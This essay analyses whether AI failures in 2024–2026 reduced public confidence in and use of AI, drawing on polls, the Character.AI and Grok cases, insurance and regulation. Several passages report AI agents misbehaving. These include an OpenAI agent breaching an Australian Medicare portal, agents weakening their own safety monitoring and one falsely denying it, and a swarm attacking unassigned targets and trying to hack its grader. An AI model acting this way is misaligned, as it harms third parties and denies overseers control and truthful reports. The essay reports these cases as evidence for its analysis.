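Character.AI runs an app where people talk to AI characters that act as friends, therapists or romantic partners. In 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself after a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with one of the app's characters, as Harrison Dupré recounts in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). His mother sued the company that October, and other families later sued too. The company settled several of the lawsuits in early 2026.

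Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A month later a new company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, made an opening offer of $10 million. Forty-two state attorneys general tried to block the sale because it included users' conversations. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them held by minors.

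The auction on 1 December raised much more. According to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs won the app, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney paid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Only $24.7 million of the winning bid was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion. The sale still needs court approval.

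The deaths and lawsuits clearly hurt Character.AI, but it had other troubles too. Google had hired its founders and licensed its technology in August 2024, two months before Setzer's mother sued. In November 2025 the company also stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Like the Zeppelin company in 1937, it withdrew a product before its customers had shown whether they would stop using it.

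The count from the attorneys general doesn't show whether adults left, because it includes accounts that people stopped using long ago. The auction is slightly better evidence. The buyer had watched the whole scandal and paid three times its opening offer for an app it plans to keep running, so the buyer presumably expects people to keep using it.

OpenAI faced similar lawsuits over ChatGPT, a far more popular product. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide, and the case received heavy coverage. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. By February 2026 it had more than 900 million, according to the Chinese news report *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* from DoNews.

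Those are the company's own worldwide figures. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed Americans about AI in April, August and November 2025. The share of adults who used it every day in their personal lives rose from 14 per cent to 19 and then 21, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). The share who never did fell from 51 per cent to 38. The change between August and November could be chance, but it's no sign that people abandoned chatbots after the Raine lawsuit.

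The effect on opinion is harder to check. In the summer of 2026, 61 per cent of Americans expected AI to harm children's safety online over the next ten years and 11 per cent expected it to help, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on two national surveys. Respondents were more pessimistic only about privacy. The deaths may well have contributed to this pessimism about children's safety, but the researchers asked the question only once, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

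### The Grok pictures

In late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real women, and of some children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Anyone could request a picture by replying to someone's post, and Grok published the result underneath, where everyone, including the victim, could see it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

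Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026. X first restricted Grok's image feature to paying customers and then, in mid-January, said it had stopped Grok from undressing real people in images. Both countries lifted their blocks within weeks.

This was the closest of the three to a vivid failure because it was sudden, millions of people could see the pictures, and an AI system had obviously made them. However, the public could also blame the men who typed the requests, or Musk, whose company had chosen looser limits than its competitors. People who didn't believe in sabotage had no similar culprits to blame for the *Hindenburg* fire.

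It is hard to tell whether Grok lost users, because the monthly audience of about 600 million that its maker, xAI, announced that January also counted users of X. Wooldridge's third link concerns confidence in AI as a whole, so use of other chatbots is the better test. ChatGPT passed 900 million weekly users in the month after the scandal.

Soon afterwards, in mid-February, YouGov (2026) found that 58 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in AI, although 63 per cent had used it. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that use had risen and opinions had worsened since April 2025. The pictures might explain some of the worsening, but so might other events in those eleven months. People didn't feel better informed after using AI more. Forty-five per cent said they knew a good amount or a great deal about it, compared with 47 per cent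 a year earlier, according to a table of trends from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

### OpenAI's agents

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a website that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it opened both public and non-public files. The Australian government heard about it only in September. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports his complaint about the months of silence. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes officials' emails and texts that show delays within the Australian government too.

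In mid-September OpenAI released six reports on its agents' misbehaviour, the first under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). On 6 October its chief executive, Sam Altman, was reported to have promised more, though none as severe as those already public (Constantin, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*, 2026). Ten days later the company described four further cases, involving financial, medical and government data, and rated two of them "critical". These brought the total to 19, most of them from May or June (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents had then falsely denied doing so.

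These incidents did little known damage, but they have high signal value in Slovic's sense. When a company takes months to discover what its own software did in someone else's computers, people have good reason to expect more such incidents. But the incidents were not vivid, because there was nothing to film and the public learned of them from written reports long afterward.

In a monthly poll taken between 17 and 20 September, just after the first six reports, 39 per cent of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). That was up from 36 per cent in August and the highest since the question was first asked in March. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin on the difference is about 4, and the rise may be chance. If the rise was real, other news could also have contributed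 to it besides the reports about agents. That month a researcher resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could threaten humanity, and 69 per cent of those polled had followed the news that AI companies themselves were calling for slower development.

The Medicare breach came too late for that poll, and all the before-and-after figures are American. They can't show what Australians made of it.

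Use of ChatGPT grew faster during these weeks than it had in the spring. It gained roughly 100 million weekly users between February and late July. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with one of the company's product managers, reports that it then gained 200 million in the two months to early November, reaching 1.2 billion. That period includes the disclosures and the Australian row. DoNews, relaying Bloomberg, reports that more than 100 million people were paying by December. In February the company had counted 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users. OpenAI announced the December figures at a briefing on personal AI agents, and it had described failures of this kind of product throughout the autumn.

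Revenue is the exception, with OpenAI's annualised figure at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, according to The Wall Street Journal, although the company says it is growing rapidly. Distrust might explain the lack of growth, but so might cheaper competitors, and distrust would be an odd reason for revenue to stall while the number of users jumped. Many users may not have connected the agents in the news with the chatbot on their phones.

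### Opinion soured before the failures

Roser compared five American surveys from 2026 that asked about AI in different words, and in all five more people were negative than positive (*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, 2026). He used only surveys that recruit people at random, which excludes online polls that anyone can join. The size of the gap depends on the question. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer in June, 37 per cent chose it, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. The gap was much smaller when Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, with 55 per cent answering harm and 34 per cent answering good.

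Pew has asked its question since 2021, when the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one, though the wording was slightly different that year. The ratio is now more than five to one, but the timing of the change weakens it as evidence for Wooldridge's third link. The concerned share rose from 38 per cent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52 per cent by August 2023, and has stayed within two points of that level since. Setzer's death, the Raine lawsuit and the Grok pictures all came later, and none visibly changed this measure, though 37 per cent of people were still in the middle and could have moved.

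So Americans seem to have turned against AI after encountering it, partly for reasons that have little to do with accidents. Gallup (2026) found that 79 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure rose by 13 points in a year. People who fear for their jobs are afraid that AI will work, and nobody disliked the *Hindenburg* for that reason. This fear should grow as AI products improve, whether or not there are accidents.

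In September, 73 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But a computer scientist quoted in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

Most critics of AI don't want to end it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI is developing too quickly, a quarter said the pace is about right and 8 per cent said it is too slow. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans chose "too quickly", but the two groups also gave similar support to promoting innovation, keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. In the Reuters poll, 55 per cent thought slowing AI down would be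 a good thing and 13 per cent a bad one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concludes from its own September poll that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it. This is a demand for regulation, well short of the loss of interest that Wooldridge has in mind.

The United States is also unusual. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). An Ipsos survey of 32 countries found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Gallup calls part of this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West", in which people in rich countries with many daily users tend to fear more for the future (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). People in all these countries could read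 about the same failures. If the failures were driving opinion, it would probably vary less between countries, unless newspapers in some of them gave the failures far more attention.

### Use has mostly risen

ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* (2026). Darth Sahara (2026), citing figures from The Information in the Russian report *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю*, says that the service was still only approaching a billion in July, seven months after OpenAI's planned date. A loss of confidence in AI could have slowed growth without stopping it. Competition from Google's and Anthropic's chatbots is an equally good explanation, and people who switched to a competitor had not lost confidence in AI.

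Use at work has grown as well. NORC found that between April and November 2025, the share of respondents who used AI daily for work rose from 15 to 23 per cent, and the share who never used it at work fell from 58 to 45 per cent. Gallup's figures for the third quarter of 2026 are lower, with 16 per cent of employees using AI daily and 53 per cent at least a few times a year. The two organisations ask different questions, so the lower figures don't mean that use has fallen. The Census Bureau, which counts firms instead of people, finds that about a quarter of American businesses use AI and that the share has risen gradually. Small and large firms count equally in that figure, which partly explains why it's so much lower than the share of employees.

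The Annenberg surveys are the best evidence on the other side. Between February–March and June–July 2026, the share of American adults who said they had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22 to 16 per cent, while the share who said they had not used it at all rose from 16 to 21 per cent. Each survey had about 1,300 respondents, most of whom took part in both, and sampling error alone would rarely produce changes that large.

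School and university holidays might explain part of the drop, since daily use among adults under 30 fell from 25 to 14 per cent, but they don't explain the fall from 17 to 11 per cent among people aged 65 and over. Some daily users seem to have cut back rather than stopped, because the share who had used AI "many times" rose slightly.

Opinion of AI did not worsen before use fell, though it should have if a public failure had caused the decline. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country was 42 per cent in the spring and 39 per cent in the summer, well within the margin of error. The Medicare breach happened in June, but nobody outside OpenAI could have been reacting to it yet. The only opinion that changed sharply was opposition to new data centres nearby, which rose from 49 to 61 per cent. The surveys show that Americans can use AI less, at least for a season, but they don't connect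 the decline to any accident.

### Why people use what they dislike

Part of the puzzle is that the polls and the user count cover different people. Most of the gloomy polls are American, while ChatGPT's users live all over the world. Even if every American used it each week, they would make up fewer than three in ten of its 1.2 billion users. The service could keep growing for a long time in countries where people like AI.

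Within the United States, the people who dislike AI most are the ones who don't use it:

| Use in the past month | Share of adults | Expect AI to be good for the country | Expect AI to be bad for the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 21% | 9% | 54% |
| Once or twice, or a few times | 45% | 14% | 40% |
| Many times, or almost every day | 34% | 29% | 29% |

*Answers to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of June and July 2026. The rest expected equal good and bad or were not sure.*

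But this explains only part of the pessimism, because non-users are just a fifth of the population and make up about 29 per cent of the pessimists. The other 71 per cent of pessimists had used AI within the past month. Even among the heaviest users, 69 per cent expected AI to be bad for privacy, the same share as among everyone else.

People can think badly of AI and still use it, because polls ask what it will do to the country or to society over ten years, while someone deciding whether to open a chatbot wants to know if it will help with a letter this afternoon. Someone who believes AI will destroy jobs may even use it more in order to keep her own. Giving it up would put her at a disadvantage and would not measurably slow AI's development.

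Habit strengthens the effect, because someone who uses a chatbot for her recipes, her spreadsheets and her son's homework has more to lose by stopping than someone who tried it once. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks as time goes on. The company has an interest in that result, but the finding agrees with Pew Research Center (2026), which reports that chatbot use has risen substantially since the summer of 2024 and that about one American adult in four now uses a chatbot every day.

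Other people use AI without having chosen to. When an employer adds AI to its email program or customer records, the number of users rises without anyone changing their mind about AI, and an employee who distrusts the software can't easily refuse it. Pew also found that about a third of Americans own a smart speaker, and that smaller numbers have a doorbell or thermostat with AI features. The owner of such a thermostat may never think of it as AI. Surveys of how often people use AI miss most of this use, and any boycott would leave most of it in place.

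These reasons explain why small failures have had little effect on use, but not all of them would hold after a large one. The public has less confidence in AI to lose than it had in airships before the *Hindenburg*, because most Americans already expect the worst of AI, though they have kept using it. But reluctant users have less reason than enthusiasts to forgive a disaster. They might quickly stop using AI if a filmed catastrophe gave them a personal reason to, such as fear that the software could hurt their families. Employees whose companies had bought the software would have to wait for their employers to decide.

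## Who could stop AI, and how wide adoption changes the answer

After a disaster, an employer deciding whether to keep using AI may wait for an insurer or a court to act. Wooldridge's fourth link holds only if lost confidence leads the people who can withhold their business, money or legal permission to do so. The fifth holds only if they keep refusing for years, in every country that could supply AI to the others.

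In 1938 one American cabinet secretary could keep the last Zeppelin from carrying passengers by refusing it helium. Nobody has that much power over AI, but several groups can stop parts of it.

### Governments and courts

Governments can act fastest against a service that one company runs. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within weeks of its first pictures digitally undressing people, and California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways six days after three of them drove into a closed section of road. Each order stopped one company's product in one place.

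General laws take longer and have so far stopped much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). OpenAI, with revenue of about $50 billion a year, takes in $1 million every ten or eleven minutes. These laws should help officials learn of a failure sooner, but they mainly require disclosure.

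On 2 December 2026 the European Union began to apply a ban on "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear naked, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban came eleven months after the Grok scandal and is probably the closest any AI law has come to the path in Wooldridge's analogy, where a public failure leads to a loss of permission. But few people would defend these apps. The amendment that banned them also postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

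In September, President Trump resisted calls for an AI slowdown even as pressure for regulation grew, Kahn (2026) reported in *Push for AI regulation mounts*. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but a federal limit on AI would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house.

American voters have found another way to obstruct AI, by opposing the data centres it runs in. In the same elections, they overwhelmingly approved candidates and ballot measures that sought to restrict new ones, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30 per cent of the capacity the US expected to add in 2028. Dan Ives, a usually optimistic technology analyst, expected companies to cancel at least a tenth of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres they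 had planned. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that all the largest cloud companies were now considering building abroad.

These voters objected to the strain on power and water supplies and to electricity bills; they were not reacting to an AI disaster. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) cites research which found that data centres raise electricity bills, especially for households. A limit on new data centres also leaves the existing ones running.

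Courts usually move more slowly and deal with one defendant at a time. The lawsuits against Character.AI lasted more than a year. Large payments have not stopped the bigger companies. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Fourteen months later it held what Croucher calls the largest public share offering ever. A judge can order a company to withdraw a product within days, but the order binds only the parties to the case.

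### Insurers

Most businesses carry liability insurance, which pays if their work injures someone or costs a client money. If a policy doesn't mention AI, it is unclear whether it covers AI's mistakes. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report that found that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI in September 2026 and that no standard was expected soon.

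Other insurers have started to exclude AI explicitly. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described them preparing to do so in July. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and through professional policies, which cover bad advice and faulty work. Some British insurers now promise in writing to cover AI, while American ones concentrate on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

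A broad AI exclusion in insurance policies could affect almost any business. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, notes that companies use AI to draft marketing and screen job applicants, and expects disputes over what the new clauses cover. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so he has a financial reason to prefer more of it.

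An insurance exclusion doesn't forbid firms to use AI, but it leaves them to pay for any damage. Suppose an AI program saves a firm $40,000 a year and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, so a firm rich enough to survive the accident should keep the program even without insurance. A small firm that the accident would bankrupt might give it up. If a disaster elsewhere convinced everyone that the chance was one in a hundred, the estimated loss would rise to $50,000 a year and the rich firm would give it up too.

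Insurers could therefore drive AI out of hospitals and vehicles, where one mistake is very expensive, while hardly affecting its use for drafting letters. They could do it fairly quickly, because business policies usually come up for renewal every year. There is little sign of this yet. Lucas reports that most clients haven't checked their cover, and customers who don't know about an exclusion won't change their behaviour in response.

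Governments can also step in where insurers won't. In 1957, when private insurers would cover only part of the cost of a reactor accident, the US Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability and promised public money for damages beyond what private insurance covered. A government that wanted AI badly enough could do the same.

### Investors, employers and users

Investors lost confidence in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, set a record on 6 October. On 5 November it fell 5.5 per cent, to about 12 per cent below that record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later in the month it lost 10 per cent in a week, its steepest weekly fall since 2020.

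None of the main reports blames an AI accident for the November rout in tech stocks. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes it to the election results, higher interest rates and doubts about whether the spending would pay off. Croucher also cites the test of Anthropic's share sale and a crisis at the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive resigned and then returned. But Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion, so its customers had not lost interest in AI.

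Investors can stop new data centres and the training of larger models within months, because both need money long before they earn any. They have much less power over the data centres and models that already exist. If the owner of a data centre goes bankrupt, the creditors can sell the building and chips to someone who will run them for as long as customers pay more than the cost of electricity and staff.

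Employers and users can act faster than anyone else. A company can switch off its AI tools in an afternoon, and a user can delete an app in seconds. Neither group had stopped using AI in large numbers by December 2026, although one pair of American surveys found less daily use that summer. After an accident, an employer could also keep the chatbot but forbid AI agents to make payments or change records without a person's approval.

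### Suppliers that nobody can recall

In 1937 one company in one country ran the only airship service across an ocean. American, Chinese and European companies now sell general-purpose AI models, and many of them compete directly. If the US government shut down every American AI company, customers elsewhere could switch to a Chinese model or to one from Mistral, in Paris.

Some of the alternatives are open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models as of 3 December 2026. A government could ban companies from offering such a model, and most large firms would probably obey, but it could not delete the copies already on disks around the world.

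Running a copy of an open-weight model is harder than storing one. Mistral's Large 4, whose weights the company released in October, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about a terabyte, more than sixty times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. A hobbyist can store the model, but a service for millions of people needs data centres full of specialised chips, which a government can find and close. Open-weight models would therefore survive almost any ban, but the business of running them would probably become much smaller.

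These chips are AI's nearest equivalent to helium. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. The United States began restricting their export to China in 2022, yet Chinese developers have stayed close behind. The comparison with helium is also limited in an important way, because an airship needed constant topping up, whereas a chip keeps working for years after its supplier refuses to sell another.

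Military interest would make a general ban even harder. The Zeppelin company lost its helium supply because of suspicions about military use, but governments view military use by their own forces differently. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that abstaining from AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. His company profits from that argument, but defence ministries find it persuasive independently of him.

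### What people would use instead

Airship passengers could switch to liners and later to aeroplanes. Whether AI has a substitute depends on the job:

| Use of AI | What people could use instead | What they would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi rides | Taxis with human drivers, the same day | Little, except Waymo's better record on crashes |
| Letters, summaries, homework | Their own effort and older software | Time |
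| Customer service | Staff, once companies had hired and trained them | Money, and months of delay |
| Programming | Human programmers | Speed; people would also have to maintain code that no person wrote |
| Finding flaws in software before attackers do | Nothing comparable while attackers keep their AI | Security |

*These entries are judgements about each use, not measurements.*

Robotaxis are the use of AI most exposed to being stopped, because taxis with human drivers already serve the same streets. Cyber-defence is the least exposed, because attackers could keep using AI even if defenders gave it up.

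As the table also suggests, the aeroplane was newer than the airship and improving faster, while the substitute for AI in most of its uses is the older way of working, which costs more and isn't getting much cheaper. In this respect, AI is more like the aeroplane than the airship. People do return to an older method after a scare, but they seldom stay with it for decades when the newer one is cheaper and still available. Returning also gets harder with time. A company that dismissed its translators five years ago cannot call them all back, and fewer students will have trained to replace them.

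For many customers, the likeliest substitute for a failed AI system is another company's AI system.

### How adoption can make things worse

Wide use gives people reasons to keep AI, but it also creates more opportunities for failure. Suppose each organisation using AI had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster each year. With 1,000 such organisations, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be 1 per cent. With 100,000 it would be 63 per cent, and with a million it would be close to certain. These figures are invented, but the risk does rise with the number of organisations if new users are about as careful as existing ones.

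Real failures are not independent, because many organisations use the same few models. A fault in one model could appear in a bank, a hospital and an airline on the same morning, much as CrowdStrike's faulty file did. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) lists heavy reliance on a few providers among the risks AI poses to companies and public authorities.

Americans experienced several major system failures within days of each other that same month. Microsoft's email and office services failed worldwide on 12 November. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the country, for only the second time since the attacks of 11 September 2001, after a flood of data disrupted radar and radio at 17 of its 22 regional control centres. On 16 November JPMorgan Chase's systems faltered for hours. That evening Markwayne Mullin, the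 homeland security secretary, told Fox News that he believed AI was to blame, citing a technology industry contact he wouldn't name, but in the same interview he called the incidents unrelated.

*The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Chase and the FAA all gave explanations other than AI, though its headline suggests AI was responsible. Microsoft blamed a bug from July, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity, and said that AI agents had nothing to do with it. Chase blamed a software bug. By early December the FAA's chief was blaming contractor errors and network glitches for the disruption to air travel, according to *Contractor errors and network glitches led to US air travel outage* (The Irish Times, 2026).

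AI may still have played an indirect part. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report that bank executives and National Security Agency sources told Congress that AI was finding so many security flaws that organisations were rushing out repairs faster than their old systems could handle. If they are right, AI can help ground an airline that has never bought any AI. The evidence is second-hand and conflicts with what the FAA and Microsoft have said.

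The outages came close to the airline failure that Wooldridge imagined, and a member of the cabinet blamed AI for them on national television. Officials nonetheless looked for the cause in bad software, contractors and old equipment. The episode is a weak test of whether one failure could stop AI, since hardly anyone was hurt and the cause was in dispute. But if people hear AI blamed for failures it may not have caused, they will more easily believe that it caused the next one.

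Debt is a more serious weakness. Technology companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits, but most of the big American cloud companies now spend more than they earn from their operations. Much of the borrowing is done by data centre owners, who borrow the cost of construction against a technology company's promise to rent the building for years. Under American accounting rules, the lease does not count as the tenant's debt until the building is in use. Meta kept the debt for its $27 billion Hyperion centre in Louisiana off its balance sheet by arranging the project through a joint venture 80 per cent owned by the investment firm Blue Owl.

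The ECB put such off-the-books commitments at more than $4 trillion for eight companies in the second quarter of 2026, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The US Federal Reserve, using a different method, counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies. Chipmakers also lend to their customers or invest in them, so the sellers' own money funds some of the demand for chips.

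Borrowing magnifies the effect of losing customers. Take a data-centre company that earns $100 million a year and owes $80 million in loan payments and other fixed costs. If revenue falls by 10 per cent, its surplus halves, from $20 million to $10 million. If it falls by more than 20 per cent, the company can't pay its lenders. An accident that merely led banks and hospitals to postpone their AI projects could therefore close companies that had no part in it. Lenders would charge everyone more, builders would abandon half-finished sites, and chipmakers would lose orders they had helped to finance. The cost of insuring against a default by CoreWeave, a heavily indebted data-centre company, reached a record in November, a sign of strain even without an accident.

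This is the best argument that adoption does not protect AI. It makes the fourth link plausible for funding but does little to support the fifth. Croucher recalls the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when companies borrowed heavily to build networks and many went bankrupt. Demand later caught up, and other firms used the cables. AI chips age faster than cables, so a long slump would waste more of the investment. But The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB also thinks cheaper AI models could lower the value of today's AI companies. Investors would then lose money because AI had become more affordable.

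### Between no effect and an end

An accident could have effects short of ending AI, and many of these have already occurred on a small scale. A company can fail, as Character.AI did, while a buyer keeps its product running. A government can ban one use, as the EU did with undressing apps.

China's pause on new robotaxi permits ended within about four months of the Wuhan failure. A national pause on training advanced models would be harder to sustain because of foreign competition. If American developers stopped for a year while Chinese developers kept up their recent pace, the Chinese developers would catch up with the best public American models after about three months. It might take them longer, since they learn a good deal from American models and the leading American companies have stronger models that haven't been released. Even so, every month of a one-sided pause would strengthen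 the case for ending it.

A serious accident could also lead to costlier regulation, with roughly the same result as for nuclear power in many countries. People would keep using the AI models they had, while better ones would arrive slowly or not at all. Millions of users might hardly notice, but investors would consider it a catastrophe.

Costly rules might also make a later accident more dangerous to AI. If audits and tests cost a hypothetical $50 million a year, they would take 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's revenue but 10 per cent of a company's revenue if it earned $500 million. Smaller developers would sell their businesses or close. Rules that reduced the chance of a disaster could therefore leave AI with fewer suppliers, and dependence on a single supplier was among the airship's greatest weaknesses.

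### The calls to slow down in September 2026

The most prominent demand for a pause of any kind came from inside the industry. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit AI and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in the race to build models that can improve themselves. In *The AI Tipping Point*, Perrigo (2026) credits his resignation with drawing attention to AI safety. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, adding that progress would still seem fast. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed with him, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

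Amodei had two reasons, according to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). The first was that AI systems across the industry, including at Anthropic, had begun to help build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei feared what a more capable swarm with the same faults might do. He warned that agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026).

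So a failure did contribute to the call for a slowdown, but not in the way Wooldridge describes. The public had no film of the swarm to watch. The incident was most informative to specialists, who could judge what the agents had tried to do, and one of those specialists ran a leading AI company. Coxon's accusation was reportedly about the race itself rather than any one accident. Both men also feared that AI was becoming too capable, which can lead to strict laws but does not make people lose interest in AI.

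The incident probably changed Amodei's timing more than his argument. He had written about these dangers for years, yet he thought a well-known 2023 call for a pause was premature because models at the time could not act as coherent agents. Agents that attacked strangers' computers made the danger concrete. His critics can also point to a commercial motive, since a general slowdown helps whoever is already ahead. He acknowledges that people have accused his company of trying to shape regulation for its own benefit.

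AI companies found it easier to agree on a slowdown than to carry one out. OpenAI said it would match Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Amodei asked for a waiver from American competition law so that rivals could coordinate (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Within a week, chatbot subscribers had sued four AI companies, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, whose company sells AI chips, told the industry to run as fast as it could, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

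In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. All five concern how companies build and test their models, and none involves the public giving up the models it already uses.
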